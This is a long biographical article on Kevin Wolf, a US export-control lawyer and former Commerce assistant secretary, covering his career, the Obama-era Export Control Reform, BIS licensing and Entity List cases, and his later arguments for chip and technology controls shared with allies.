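# Kevin Wolf: his career in US export controls and his public views on chips and AI

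## Legal training, early practice and the rules he worked with (1988–2010)

Kevin J. Wolf is an American lawyer who specialises in export controls, the government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. He was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from 2010 to 2017 and is now a partner at the law firm Akin. People who follow AI chip policy come across his name because his old office is part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the US rules on selling such chips abroad, and because he has often testified to Congress about export controls since leaving office.

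BIS's latest rule on the subject, issued on 16 November 2026, adds controls on advanced semiconductors and on some remote access to computing power in foreign data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export controls were less prominent when Wolf entered the field. He told the Senate in February 2023 that they were once "a relatively obscure regulatory compliance area", in testimony excerpted as *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*.

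### Education and work at Bryan Cave

Wolf earned a BA from the University of Missouri in Columbia in 1988, then a law degree and an MA in public affairs from the University of Minnesota in 1992. Akin's biography, *Kevin J. Wolf*, also lists his admission to the bar in Missouri and the District of Columbia.

In 1993 he joined Bryan Cave, an international law firm, and later became a partner in its Washington office. The White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts, 12/17/09* (2009) describes a practice that covered most of international trade law and focused on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which recur throughout his career. He also advised on Treasury Department sanctions, the rules against joining foreign boycotts that the US does not support, and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids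 bribing foreign officials.

He stayed at the firm for nearly 17 years, according to his official BIS biography, *Kevin J. Wolf*. His clients were mostly American companies of all sizes and their foreign affiliates. In his prepared Senate testimony, *Statement of Kevin Wolf* (2010), he said he explained to companies how to comply with "the 'law and the lore'" of the regulations and helped them apply for government permission when a transaction required it. The lore was presumably the agency habits and informal interpretations that a newcomer could not learn from the printed text. He also defended companies in enforcement cases, some of which lasted years, according to Akin Gump's announcement of his hiring.

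In 1996–97 Wolf held a role unrelated to trade, as assistant special counsel to the House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct (now the Committee on Ethics) in the investigation of Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Precedents of the House*, the case passed to a special select committee when a new Congress opened in January 1997. The resulting report, *In the Matter of Representative Newt Gingrich* (1997), came out on 17 January.

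### How US export controls work

Wolf summed up his whole career in one sentence on *Getting Export Controls Right, With Kevin Wolf* (2023), a podcast episode from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Export controls, he said, govern the export, re-export and transfer of commodities, software, technology and sometimes services to particular destinations, end uses and end users, for national security or foreign policy reasons.

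Under US export rules, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export moves an item subject to those rules from one foreign country to another, and a transfer passes it to a new user or use within the same foreign country. Commodities are physical things. Technology is the information needed to make or use them, so a drawing or a spoken explanation can need a licence, just as a machine can.

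Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". BIS (2008) listed the case of J. Reece Roth under deemed exports in a summary of its enforcement work. A jury convicted Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, in September 2008 on 18 counts of conspiracy and violations of the Arms Export Control Act. He had conspired to pass technical data to Chinese and Iranian nationals through a Tennessee company. The data came from an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, which steer airflow, for a military drone.

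The State Department administers the ITAR, which cover weapons, other listed defence articles and related services. Commerce, through BIS, administers the EAR, which cover dual-use items (those with both civil and military uses), ordinary commercial goods and, since the reforms of Wolf's time in office, many less sensitive military items. An exporter must first determine jurisdiction, meaning which of the two sets of rules applies to a product. The next step is classification, which means finding the entry on the relevant control list that describes the product, or establishing that no entry does. Only then can the exporter work out whether a given sale needs a licence.

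Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. Pressure gauges above a certain accuracy, for example, are on the control list because they are useful in uranium enrichment plants as well as semiconductor factories. Selling one to some countries requires a licence, but not to others. A cheaper, unlisted gauge can go to most buyers without a BIS licence. That changes if the buyer is on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations to which even otherwise uncontrolled items may need a licence, or if the seller knows that the gauge will serve a prohibited end use such as a missile programme.

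BIS reviews licence applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and with help from the intelligence agencies. The Washington Times (2010) reported that more than 20,000 export licences were processed in 2008, before Wolf arrived.

### From COCOM to the four regimes

National controls of this kind do little if a buyer can get the same item from another country. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies addressed this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in Paris, where members agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet Union and other communist states. In the ITIF interview, Wolf described the controls of that period as strategic and countrywide. They were meant to contain the Soviet bloc as a whole and could cover items without a close link to a particular weapon.

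COCOM operated without a treaty. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* counts 17 member states, of which only the United States imposed re-export controls. A French firm that bought an American computer was therefore still subject to US rules if it wanted to resell it, whereas France had no further control over French computers once they were sold abroad.

How well COCOM worked is still disputed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that its controls grew in scope over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies despite them. ChinaTalk concludes that COCOM worked for practical purposes, although Cold War officials constantly complained that it did not. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* also calls the controls successful, but attributes much of this to the Soviet and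 Chinese economies having chosen to trade little with the West, which left less trade to police. These judgments are partly compatible, because controls can fail to stop many transfers and still make an adversary pay more and wait longer for the technology it gets.

COCOM ceased to exist in 1994. By 1996 four separate arrangements covered the field, and the aim had moved from containing a bloc to stopping the spread of weapons:

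- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and the means of making them.
- The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could go into chemical or biological weapons.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, covers conventional arms and the dual-use goods and technologies related to them.

The regimes are political commitments without legal force. Members agree on lists of items, and each government then writes the lists into its own law. Wolf said that, in practice, governments would refuse exports headed for weapons programmes, terrorists or sanctioned destinations, and would otherwise generally approve commercial items for commercial uses.

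All four regimes work by consensus, so one member can block any change to a list. This matters more than it did under COCOM, because COCOM's targets were not members, whereas Russia belongs to every regime but the Australia Group. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. Most allied governments built their export control laws around the four lists, and Wolf told ITIF that those laws, and the outlook of the officials who run them, are in many ways a "time capsule" of the years after the Cold War. The United States kept wider legal powers to act alone. Wolf practised in this system from 1993 on, and much of his later argument concerns its limits.

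### Nomination and the Senate hearing

President Obama announced on 17 December 2009 that he intended to nominate Wolf as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration. The administration had already promised to overhaul the rules, an effort that became the Export Control Reform initiative. According to Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Speaks with American Shipper on His Service* (2017), Wolf later told the magazine *American Shipper* about the barriers between the agencies that share export control, and the magazine's article said he was hired to break them down.

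The Senate Banking Committee heard Wolf and six other nominees on 21 January 2010 (*Nominations of: Kevin Wolf…*, 2010). Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas, a family friend, introduced him and said that he knew better than most former prosecutors what makes companies comply. In his prepared statement, Wolf called national security the bureau's top priority. He added that outdated or unfairly applied controls burden the economy without making anyone safer, and can reduce security if they push manufacturing and development into countries with weak export controls.

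Christopher Dodd, the chairman, asked the usual question about balancing security and trade. "I don't necessarily see it as a question of balance," Wolf answered; he saw it as a question of national security. He said the economic benefit comes from clear, current rules, and that his priority would be to keep the control lists up to date. Dodd also asked about foreign availability, the principle that a control makes little sense if buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. Wolf said that officials must always take it into account but that it could not be the only criterion, since "there are going to be circumstances where unilateral controls are important". He nonetheless became known in later years as a critic of controls that the United States imposes alone.

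Senator Richard Shelby followed up in writing, and Wolf's replies were often guarded. Shelby complained that many entries on the Entity List had stood for almost ten years without an address or known aliases, and that recent additions covered smugglers and middlemen but not the missile and weapons programmes they supplied. Wolf replied that he could not judge the list without seeing the intelligence behind it. But he called it central to the need for "more targeted end-user and end-use specific controls", as opposed to controls based solely on the country of destination. He was also cautious about the Validated End-User programme, under which approved foreign companies receive controlled dual-use goods without individual licences. He thought it sound in principle and apparently important to trade relations with China, and he promised to review it.

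He was most specific where he could draw on his legal practice. Shelby had asked whether sales contracts should make foreign resellers pay fixed damages for breaking US re-export rules. Wolf favoured compliance clauses, but said that the parties rarely enforce the damages and that fear of a government investigation deters people more. He said the clauses are useful mainly because inexperienced buyers learn from them that the rules exist, and that they become boilerplate if a company never trains its own staff on what they mean. For goods bought in the United States and then smuggled out, he called for vigorous action against companies that "self blind" by deliberately cutting off information that would alert them to a violation.

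### The recusal question and confirmation

No senator at the hearing raised Wolf's former clients, but The Washington Times did a week later, on 28 January. The paper reported, from his financial disclosure form, that he had given export and other legal advice to 36 companies, including Boeing, Raytheon, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, the oil services group Schlumberger and PayPal. It also reported that he had raised at least $50,000 for Obama's election. The administration's ethics rules barred appointees from "particular matters" involving former employers or clients, and several of these companies were the kind that deal with BIS. Scott Amey, general counsel of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that Wolf might have to withdraw from many of his duties, and that real or apparent conflicts of interest could then hinder his work for taxpayers.

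Wolf declined to comment. Ben LaBolt, a White House spokesman, replied that Wolf would recuse himself for two years from particular matters in which former clients were parties or represented parties. LaBolt said career ethics officials had reviewed the client list and concluded that Wolf could still do the job, given the thousands of American companies he had never worked for.

The reply has some force, though the number of companies is a weak argument when they include some of the country's largest defence exporters. The narrowness of the bar probably mattered more. LaBolt's description plainly covers a licence application from Boeing, but it would seem not to cover a regulation that applies to every aircraft manufacturer, because such a regulation names no party. Writing regulations was a large part of what the administration wanted Wolf to do. Part of Amey's worry remains, since former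 clients would have an interest in those general rules too.

The Senate confirmed Wolf by unanimous consent on 11 February 2010, as one of 27 nominees approved together (Congressional Record, *Executive Calendar*, 2010). He took the oath of office on 19 February.

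## Assistant Secretary of Commerce: rewriting the control lists and deciding licences (2010–2017)

Wolf took office six months after President Obama ordered a review of the export control system. The Export Control Reform initiative that followed lasted throughout his seven years at Commerce, and Akin Gump later called him a central strategist, negotiator and implementer of it. He was also in charge of BIS's export regulations and of a licensing system that handled nearly 40,000 applications and other submissions a year.

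### What the reform set out to fix

The State Department's munitions list, part of the ITAR, covered complete weapons and almost any part designed or modified for one. At a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing on 24 April 2013, recorded in *Export Control Reform* (2013), Thomas Kelly of the State Department said that the nuts and bolts of an F-16 fighter needed individual licences just as the aircraft did, and so did conversations with the buyer about how to use them. By 2009 his department was processing more than 80,000 licence applications a year, and it spent as much time on sales to the closest allies as on sales to the rest of the world.

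The ITAR also applied to any product that contained a part it controlled. A foreign company that used a single American bolt from the munitions list needed US permission to re-export the finished product, so some manufacturers avoided American parts and sold their goods as "ITAR-free". Wolf, who testified alongside Kelly, said he had seen this firsthand in more than 20 years in the field. He argued that the rules harmed security by making it harder for allied forces to work with American ones, driving foreign firms to other suppliers, and taking officials' attention away from the sales that mattered.

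The administration's eventual aim was one control list, one licensing agency, one computer system and one agency to coordinate enforcement. A single licensing agency needed an act of Congress, but rewriting the lists did not. Wolf explained the rewrite to exporters in a speech on 31 August 2010, which BIS published. Officials would turn the munitions list into a "positive list", which names items or gives measurable specifications, instead of relying on why a part was designed. Together with matching changes to the Commerce Control List, part of the EAR, this would draw a "bright line" between State's items and Commerce's. Wolf told the House Small Business Committee in *Opening Remarks of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016) that, before these changes, deciding which list covered an item had been "more a function of lore rather than law".

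In 2010 Wolf expected to sort items into three tiers of sensitivity, and to use the phrase "specially designed" only where international commitments required it or no other reasonable option existed. By the 2013 hearing he had dropped the tiers from his account, and a new definition of "specially designed" had become central to it. The definition became central because a munitions list that names particular parts leaves out all the others, and Commerce needed a phrase that would cover them.

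The parts removed from the munitions list went into a new group of entries on the Commerce list, called the "600 series". James Hursch of the Defense Department used the F-16 to illustrate the division to the committee. The aircraft stayed on the munitions list, along with its missile launchers, radar warning receivers and missile warning systems. Its wings, rudders, fuel tanks and landing gear moved to the Commerce list. An F-16 cannot fly without them, but Defense's experts judged that they did not provide a critical military capability.

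State and Commerce published the first final rules, for aircraft and engines, on 16 April 2013, which took effect in October. Rules for other categories followed over the next few years. In 2016 Wolf said hundreds of thousands of items had been moved, mostly parts and components.

### A fuel pump and a bolt under the new rules

Suppose a small American company makes a fuel pump that fits only the F-16. Under the old rules, it had to register with the State Department and pay an annual fee even if it never exported, and it needed a purchase order before it could apply for a licence. Under the new rules, it first checks whether the munitions list names the pump. Hursch's examples did not include fuel pumps, but the pump would presumably move to Commerce, as the fuel tank did.

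The company then applies the definition of "specially designed". The definition first catches any part for use in a controlled aircraft. It then releases the part if one of several exclusions applies, for example if an equivalent part is already in serial production for an uncontrolled product, or if State or Commerce has ruled that the part is not controlled. A company that relies on its intent when developing a part must prove that intent with documents from the time. Wolf told the committee that this requirement would stop manufacturers from reclassifying a product after the fact. The F-16 pump meets none of the exclusions, so it belongs in the 600 series.

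Pumps in the 600 series need a licence for every country except Canada, unless an exception applies, and BIS will refuse a licence for China or any other country under a US arms embargo. The most important exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers 36 allied and partner countries. A pump for Norway's air force could be exported without a licence if it was for the Norwegian government's own use, State or Commerce had approved every foreign party on an earlier licence, and those parties agreed in writing to follow the EAR and accept US checks on where the pump ended up.

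The rules on foreign products also change. If a European manufacturer builds the pump into its own equipment, US jurisdiction generally ends when controlled American content makes up less than 25 percent of the value. For countries under an arms embargo, a single American 600 series part keeps the equipment under US controls.

The test for the bolt is much simpler, because the definition releases fasteners, washers, spacers, insulators, grommets, bushings, springs, wires and solder, whatever their shape. A bolt made in an odd size for the F-16 is therefore no longer a military item, and the company can usually ship it without a licence, subject to embargoes and the rules on prohibited users and uses.

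ProPublica's *In Big Win for Defense Industry, Obama Rolls Back Limits on Arms* gave propeller blades, brake pads and tyres as examples of aircraft parts that could now go to almost any country with little oversight. Some military parts needed a licence only for China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

In his prepared statement for the 2013 hearing, Wolf estimated that the items moving to Commerce accounted for about 40,000 State Department licences, and that the exception for allies could eliminate half of them.

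### The critics' case and Wolf's answer

ProPublica's article appeared the day before the first rules took effect, and much of the criticism in it came from people who had enforced the old ones. Steven Pelak, who had recently left the Justice Department after overseeing prosecutions for export violations, said that Iran was always looking for spare parts for its old American jets. He said that licences gave investigators a paper trail inside the United States, and that without it "you put the investigation overseas." In The Hill's *Export control overhaul sparks national security scrap*, he called the reform "a major deregulation".

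The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), whose general counsel had raised doubts about Wolf's nomination, objected to how officials described the change. According to POGO's *More than F-16 Bolts*, they kept talking about bolts and brake pads while unarmed Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, amphibious ships and military vehicles also moved to Commerce. The lawyers Brittany Benowitz and Barry Kellman asked whether items that moved would still be subject to the Foreign Assistance Act, which bars munitions for foreign security forces that commit human rights abuses. ProPublica reported that Commerce would review exports for human rights risks as a matter of policy, whereas the law required State to do so.

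Wolf told The Hill that it was "completely untrue" that the reform would weaken national security. In written answers to the House committee, he said that the arms embargo on China would apply to every item moved to the Commerce list, and that BIS would extend it to military items that had been on that list since the early 1990s. A complete helicopter would not qualify automatically for the exception for allies; the exporter would have to request eligibility, and the agencies would review the request together. He also argued that enforcement would grow, since Commerce's investigators would join those already pursuing such cases at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. His superior, Eric Hirschhorn, and Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department made the same point in *Export Control Reform Tightens U.S. Arms Embargoes*, writing that Commerce had more than 100 special agents who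 worked only on export violations, while State had no such force.

His answer is strongest on China. POGO's *Growing Concerns Over Deregulation of Arms Export Controls* argued that the new rules left a gap there, citing the case of Pratt & Whitney Canada, which pleaded guilty in 2012 to exporting engine control software that helped China develop an attack helicopter. POGO thought it "very possible" that the new rules would not have required a licence for the software. That would be true only if the software fell outside the 600 series, for instance because it was equivalent to a civil version. Otherwise, BIS's policy would have been to refuse the licence.

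The critics had a better case on oversight. Wolf often said that the reform had moved items without decontrolling them. The items did remain under BIS's jurisdiction, but when a shipment needs no licence, no official sees it in advance, and control depends on the exporter's records and later checks. In its budget request for 2014, BIS predicted that licence numbers would double and that, with the same enforcement staff, it could complete intelligence reviews on less than 8 percent of the parties to licences of interest. The committee's chairman, Ed Royce, quoted this forecast to Wolf and asked how significant the gap was. Wolf replied that BIS was looking for resources with other agencies and that every disputed application would get an intelligence report, but he did not say how significant the gap was.

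Other objections were economic. Representative Brad Sherman worried that easier exports of blueprints and tooling would send production abroad, and asked whether anyone had checked for this before moving an item. Kelly answered that the test was whether the item helped preserve America's military advantage. Wolf argued that the reform would help domestic suppliers, because foreign firms would have less reason to avoid American parts.

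After leaving office, Wolf told the trade magazine Microwave Journal that the reform had met its goals of closer military cooperation with allies, less avoidance of American parts, more attention to risky transactions and more predictable rules. The reform did not merge the licensing agencies into one, but according to Akin Gump, he considered removing barriers between them his biggest accomplishment. These judgments are hard to check, since BIS lacks the resources to properly evaluate how effective most of its controls are, as Wolf (2024) said in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*.

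### How licence disputes are settled

Moving an item to Commerce also changed who made the final decision on exporting it. Representative Eliot Engel asked whether State and Defense would still have a veto over exports of the items that moved. They would not, but they could appeal, in principle as far as the President.

Staff at Commerce, State, Defense and Energy first review an application. If they disagree, an agency can take it to the Operating Committee, a group of more senior career officials that meets weekly and whose chair decides. An agency that objects to the chair's decision can go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which Wolf chaired. Each of the four departments has one vote there, cast by an assistant secretary or a delegate. Above that committee are the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board and then the President.

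Agencies escalate few licence applications. In his 2024 testimony, Wolf gave figures for fiscal 2021, well after he had left office. BIS processed 41,446 applications that year. Agencies escalated 568 of them (about 1.4 percent) to the Operating Committee and 80 (roughly one in 520) to the Advisory Committee. Wolf recalled that when he chaired the Advisory Committee, almost all of its licence decisions were unanimous, whether to approve or to deny. According to the State Department's written answers to the 2013 hearing, Commerce had found no record of a case going higher than that committee since the procedure began in December 1995.

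Despite these numbers, the agencies may not always have agreed. Wolf acknowledged that their staff sometimes disagree strongly, and he was careful to say that the other departments had agreed to every licence BIS issued, "or not escalated" it. An official who expects to lose may not bother to appeal.

The argument at each stage is supposed to be about the licensing policy for the item, buyer and destination. The regulations presume approval for some exports and denial for others, without defining either presumption. Wolf reads a presumption of approval to mean that the government needs negative information, such as signs of diversion, to refuse a licence, and a presumption of denial to mean that the applicant and any agency on its side must convince the other agencies. He opposed letting one department veto licences or issue them over the others' objections, partly because requiring several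 departments to agree protects the process if outside pressure influences one of them.

Wolf also worked with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Akin Gump described him as the main senior Commerce official responsible for that work, and AAEI, a trade association, lists him as one of the department's representatives. The work overlaps with export controls because a foreign company can obtain a technology by buying the firm that owns it as well as by importing it.

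### Supercomputers, intrusion software and ZTE

The reform was mostly about items, but the Entity List also grew while Wolf was in office. In October 2012 BIS added 165 companies and individuals that it linked to a procurement network for Russian military and intelligence customers. Wolf told the House committee that listing drove front companies out of business and led legitimate ones to change their behaviour. A committee of several departments votes on listings, so Wolf did not decide them alone.

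In February 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors to build Tianhe-1A and its successor Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. BIS said it believed the computers were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". The US government had already refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2. In June 2016 China unveiled a faster machine, Sunway TaihuLight, built with Chinese-designed processors. Chinese engineers had been working on that line of chips for years, so the listing cannot have started the project, but it did not keep China from the top of the rankings.

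The intrusion software proposal caused BIS more trouble in the United States. At the 2013 hearing, Representative Chris Smith had asked Wolf about American surveillance technology reaching repressive governments. Wolf said that officials were spending a lot of time on the problem and wanted to act "without creating unintended consequences". That December, Wassenaar Arrangement members agreed to control systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, meaning code that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed a rule to carry out the agreement.

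Security researchers and technology companies objected strongly. They use the same kinds of tools to test their own networks, and they exchange details of newly found flaws with colleagues abroad. Under the proposal, much of that could have required a licence, as could a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office, because of the rule on deemed exports. BIS received more than 260 comments and said it would not go straight to a final rule. Wolf testified for Commerce when two House subcommittees took up the matter on 12 January 2016. The control itself was written too broadly for the work it affected, but Wassenaar's members had adopted it by consensus and all of them had to agree to any change. The administration announced that March it would try to renegotiate the control, and the members agreed on changes in December 2017, after Wolf had left.

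ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, was a more conventional enforcement case with unusually large stakes. In March 2016 BIS put the company and three affiliates on the Entity List after obtaining internal ZTE documents that described how to use shell companies to send controlled American goods to Iran. Because ZTE relied on American components, the listing threatened its business and that of its suppliers. Within weeks BIS issued a temporary licence that let most trade resume while the company cooperated, and renewed it several times. ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017, two months after Wolf's departure, and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, part of them suspended. Wolf was in private practice when Commerce cut the company off again in 2018 for breaking the settlement. When Microwave Journal asked him whether that step was warranted, he said many things about the case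 had surprised him, but he did not know enough about what had happened behind the scenes to judge.

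## Return to private practice and the case for controls shared with allies (2017–2024)

Wolf left government in January 2017 and joined Akin Gump, which announced his arrival on January 23. He went back to advising companies on export rules, some of which he had helped to write. Akin's biography of him lists ten times he testified between September 2017 and May 2024 before congressional committees and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

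### Clients, monitoring work and disclosure

The biography describes his clients by type without naming them. He advises American semiconductor and other technology companies on the EAR, including what they may do with foreign firms on the Entity List. For space, launch and aircraft companies, he works on jurisdiction, classification and licensing under the EAR and the ITAR. Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Named to U.S. Chamber’s Defense and Aerospace Export Council* reports that he also joined the council, which the US Chamber of Commerce runs to make American defence exporters more competitive.

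Wolf has also monitored a company for the State Department. A firm that settles ITAR charges may have to sign a consent agreement, under which an outside "special compliance officer" checks that it follows the rules and the terms of the settlement. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, identifies the company Wolf monitored only as a defence contractor. It is very probably L3Harris Technologies, because Wolf links to the State Department's announcement of its settlement with L3Harris when he mentions the role in his testimony for the commission's May 2024 hearing, *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the US-China Playing Field*.

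L3Harris settled in September 2019. According to Winston & Strawn's *Whether to Voluntarily Disclose Potential ITAR Violations and the Lesson from L3Harris* (2019), the charges included unauthorised exports of defence articles and false statements, and the company accepted a $13 million penalty, a special compliance officer and two outside audits. Inside Defense's *L3Harris agrees to $13 million settlement following ITAR violations* reported that half of the money could go towards fixing the company's compliance systems. The agreement was to last three years, yet Wolf told a House subcommittee on 11 May 2023, in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, that he was still monitoring "a large US company". The department may have extended the agreement, or Wolf may have been monitoring a different firm by then.

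He was also a non-resident senior fellow at CSET. He still listed the position as current in May 2024, but CSET's page now describes it in the past tense.

When he testified, Wolf disclosed these interests in general terms. He opened his statements to the House subcommittee and the commission by naming Akin and CSET. He said the views were his own and that he was not advocating any change in law or regulation "on behalf of another". He used the same words at a Senate hearing in February 2023, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*. The House and commission statements name no clients, so a listener could not tell which of his proposals would help or hurt companies that paid him. This was not unusual. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's under secretary in 2019 and later became a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein, appeared beside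 him in May 2023. She too said her views were not those of her firm or its clients.

Swanson (2021) reported in the New York Times that critics thought BIS had given companies and industry groups too much influence. They were criticizing the agency, which Wolf had left four years earlier, not his legal practice. The criticism is still relevant to him because he now advises companies that his old bureau regulates.

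### The 2018 Act and section 1758

Four of Wolf's appearances came between September 2017 and April 2018, while Congress was rewriting the laws on foreign investment and export controls together. Some members wanted CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments, to also review American companies' joint ventures abroad. According to a report by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Congress dropped that idea in exchange for a new duty to control exports of important technologies. The duty became section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The act also gave BIS permanent legal authority over dual-use exports.

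Wolf supported the outcome. He told Microwave Journal that earlier versions of the 2018 legislation would have burdened American companies and might have overwhelmed the government enough to harm security. In Akin Gump's *The National Law Journal Names Kevin Wolf a Technology Trailblazer*, he said that several of his suggestions were "ultimately reflected" in the investment and export control bills.

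Section 1758 requires the Commerce Department to keep working with other agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are "essential" to US national security and that existing controls miss. Congress defined none of these terms. Before imposing a control, officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. They must also give the public a chance to comment. If the United States acts alone, the control is supposed to become multilateral within three years unless there is a good reason to keep it unilateral.

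Wolf wanted the section because he thought older controls concentrated on the inputs to existing weapons and paid too little attention to what new technologies might make possible. To choose technologies, he recommends starting from a weapon or intelligence system that exists or could reasonably exist, listing its critical components, and working back to the commercial goods needed to make them. He expects the answer to differ by sector. China and the United States depend heavily on each other in semiconductors but not at all in quantum computing. AI is diffuse, and the United States and its allies hold few chokepoints in batteries and biotechnology.

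The House majority thought BIS had hardly used the section. It took "emerging" to mean technologies that had never been on the Commerce Control List, and "foundational" to mean those that BIS had removed and might need to restore. It counted no foundational controls. Nearly all the emerging ones had come through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which usually takes so long that a technology has already emerged by the time the process ends. In 2022 BIS stopped distinguishing the two kinds and began to call them all "Section 1758 technologies". Nikakhtar (2023) put the number of technologies identified at roughly 50. She pointed out that a new technology falls into EAR99, the category for unlisted goods, and faces the same licence requirements as tables and chairs until BIS lists it.

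Wolf replied that section 1758 calls for a continuing process, not a single published list. He also argued that BIS's October 2022 controls on chips for China met the section's "spirit and purpose". But BIS had deliberately issued those controls under other powers to avoid waiting for public comments. The example therefore also counts against the section, because officials who wanted a major new control quickly avoided the procedure Congress had written for that purpose.

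### The argument for acting together

ECRA let the United States control more exports, but it could not make other countries do the same. Wolf's main public argument in these years was that other countries had to expand their controls too, and he made it most fully to the commission in 2024.

Wolf argues that the threat has changed. The regimes of the 1990s regulate weapons and items with an identifiable link to making or using them, which he calls "classical" controls. They date from a time when it was easier to tell civil customers from military ones. China's policy of military-civil fusion now makes civilian technology available to its armed forces, and advanced computing can improve many weapons without being part of any of them. Wolf therefore wants to supplement the classical controls with "strategic" ones on certain technologies for certain countries.

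At conferences abroad he explains this using the example of a missile. A classical control covers the radiation-hardened chip inside the missile. Moving his arm to the left, he adds the supercomputer that designs the missile, then the chips in the supercomputer, the machines that make those chips, and the Americans who keep the machines running. The chain has no obvious end, since almost any advanced technology eventually leads to a weapon. Wolf treats where to draw the line as a separate question from whether the motive is sound, and says that industry and government have to keep adjusting the line.

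The old regimes cannot easily take on this wider task, because Russia can block changes in most of them. After Wassenaar's meeting of December 2022 produced "little more than a few grammatical changes", Wolf guessed that the Russian delegation had vetoed everything of substance. He contrasts Wassenaar with the Australia Group, to which neither Russia nor China belongs. In recent years that group has added controls on peptide synthesisers, novichok nerve agents and software for making DNA. Removing Russia's veto would solve only part of the problem, though, because even the Australia Group cannot list a DNA sequencer that police use for surveillance. Its mandate covers only chemical and biological weapons.

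If the regimes are deadlocked, the United States can act alone, and Wolf agrees that this nearly always works at first in sectors that American companies dominate. Over time, foreign competitors sell the buyer a substitute and invest the income in better products. Foreign manufacturers also replace American parts, software and tools so that US law no longer applies to their goods, and American companies gain a reason to develop technology abroad. The target still gets the item, and the American supplier loses the business. How long this takes depends on the technology. Wolf had already seen something similar happen with "ITAR-free" products.

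Wolf also argues that controls meant to protect American industry will "always eventually" do the opposite, because no ally will join a control whose purpose is to help American companies. The countries that make the item therefore have to act together, and each has to believe that its own security is at stake. He calls such controls plurilateral.

His best evidence is the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In his House testimony, he called the coalition of 38 countries restricting exports to Russia "effectively a fifth export control regime". With allied laws in force, the coalition could stop goods made without any American technology, and a European company gained little by removing American parts from its designs. He said there was little left to control and the main problem had become enforcement, especially against middlemen. He did not claim that the coalition had cut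 Russia off. Russia was also an unusually favourable case for cooperation because it had started a war in Europe.

### Exceptions and proposals

Wolf allows several exceptions. He says the United States should not wait for anyone before restricting instruments of torture, mass surveillance equipment and other items used in human rights abuses, and calls this a moral duty even when the control is less effective. He says it may also act alone where it has a unique advantage in a technology that matters for security, or where a control would prevent harm to soldiers or others. Emerging technologies can justify a unilateral control too, but under ECRA's three-year rule officials should expect allies to follow soon. He declined to judge the Entity List as a whole, saying this would require almost a company-by-company analysis.

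For everything else he wanted new institutions. In May 2022 he and Emily Weinstein of CSET argued for another multilateral regime in an article, "COCOM's daughter?". In later testimony he proposed that this regime cover weapons-related items that Russia keeps off the existing regimes' lists, strategic technologies outside those regimes' mandates, and items used in human rights abuses. It would also deal with unlisted goods and services going to dangerous users. Most allies would first need new laws, since their current ones cover little beyond the four existing regimes' lists. He also wanted a special envoy, with staff and technical expertise, to go "country to country to country", listening to objections and explaining the security case. Wolf considered this a full-time job that existing officials could not do on top of their own.

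He also offered the commission 16 ideas for incentives to get allies to join. Some concerned export controls themselves, such as requiring fewer licences for trusted foreign companies, or requiring licences even for close allies until they adopted the same controls. Others went well beyond export controls and included membership of the G7, lower tariffs, access to federal procurement, more work visas, and a small exception to the Jones Act, which protects American shipping. Wolf called this the least developed part of his testimony and said most of the ideas were "probably bad ideas for other reasons".

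More practically, he proposed a new Commerce office to study whether controls prevent their target from obtaining an item from any source and what they cost American industry, and to report regularly to Congress. He told the House that BIS needed at least twice its budget, and perhaps four times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). The House majority accepted that BIS had poor computer systems and too few China specialists, but it also reported former officials' view that the bureau's culture was more to blame than its budget.

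### Delay and the Chinese market

Wolf told the commission that calling plurilateral controls an excuse not to act is backwards, because controls without allies eventually fail. Insisting on allies could still become a reason to do nothing, but his exceptions partly address this by allowing the United States to act first when the need is urgent. The House majority wrote of a "narrowing window" in which controls could still keep new industries from growing up in China, but it also recommended more agreements with allies and cited Wolf on Wassenaar's paralysis.

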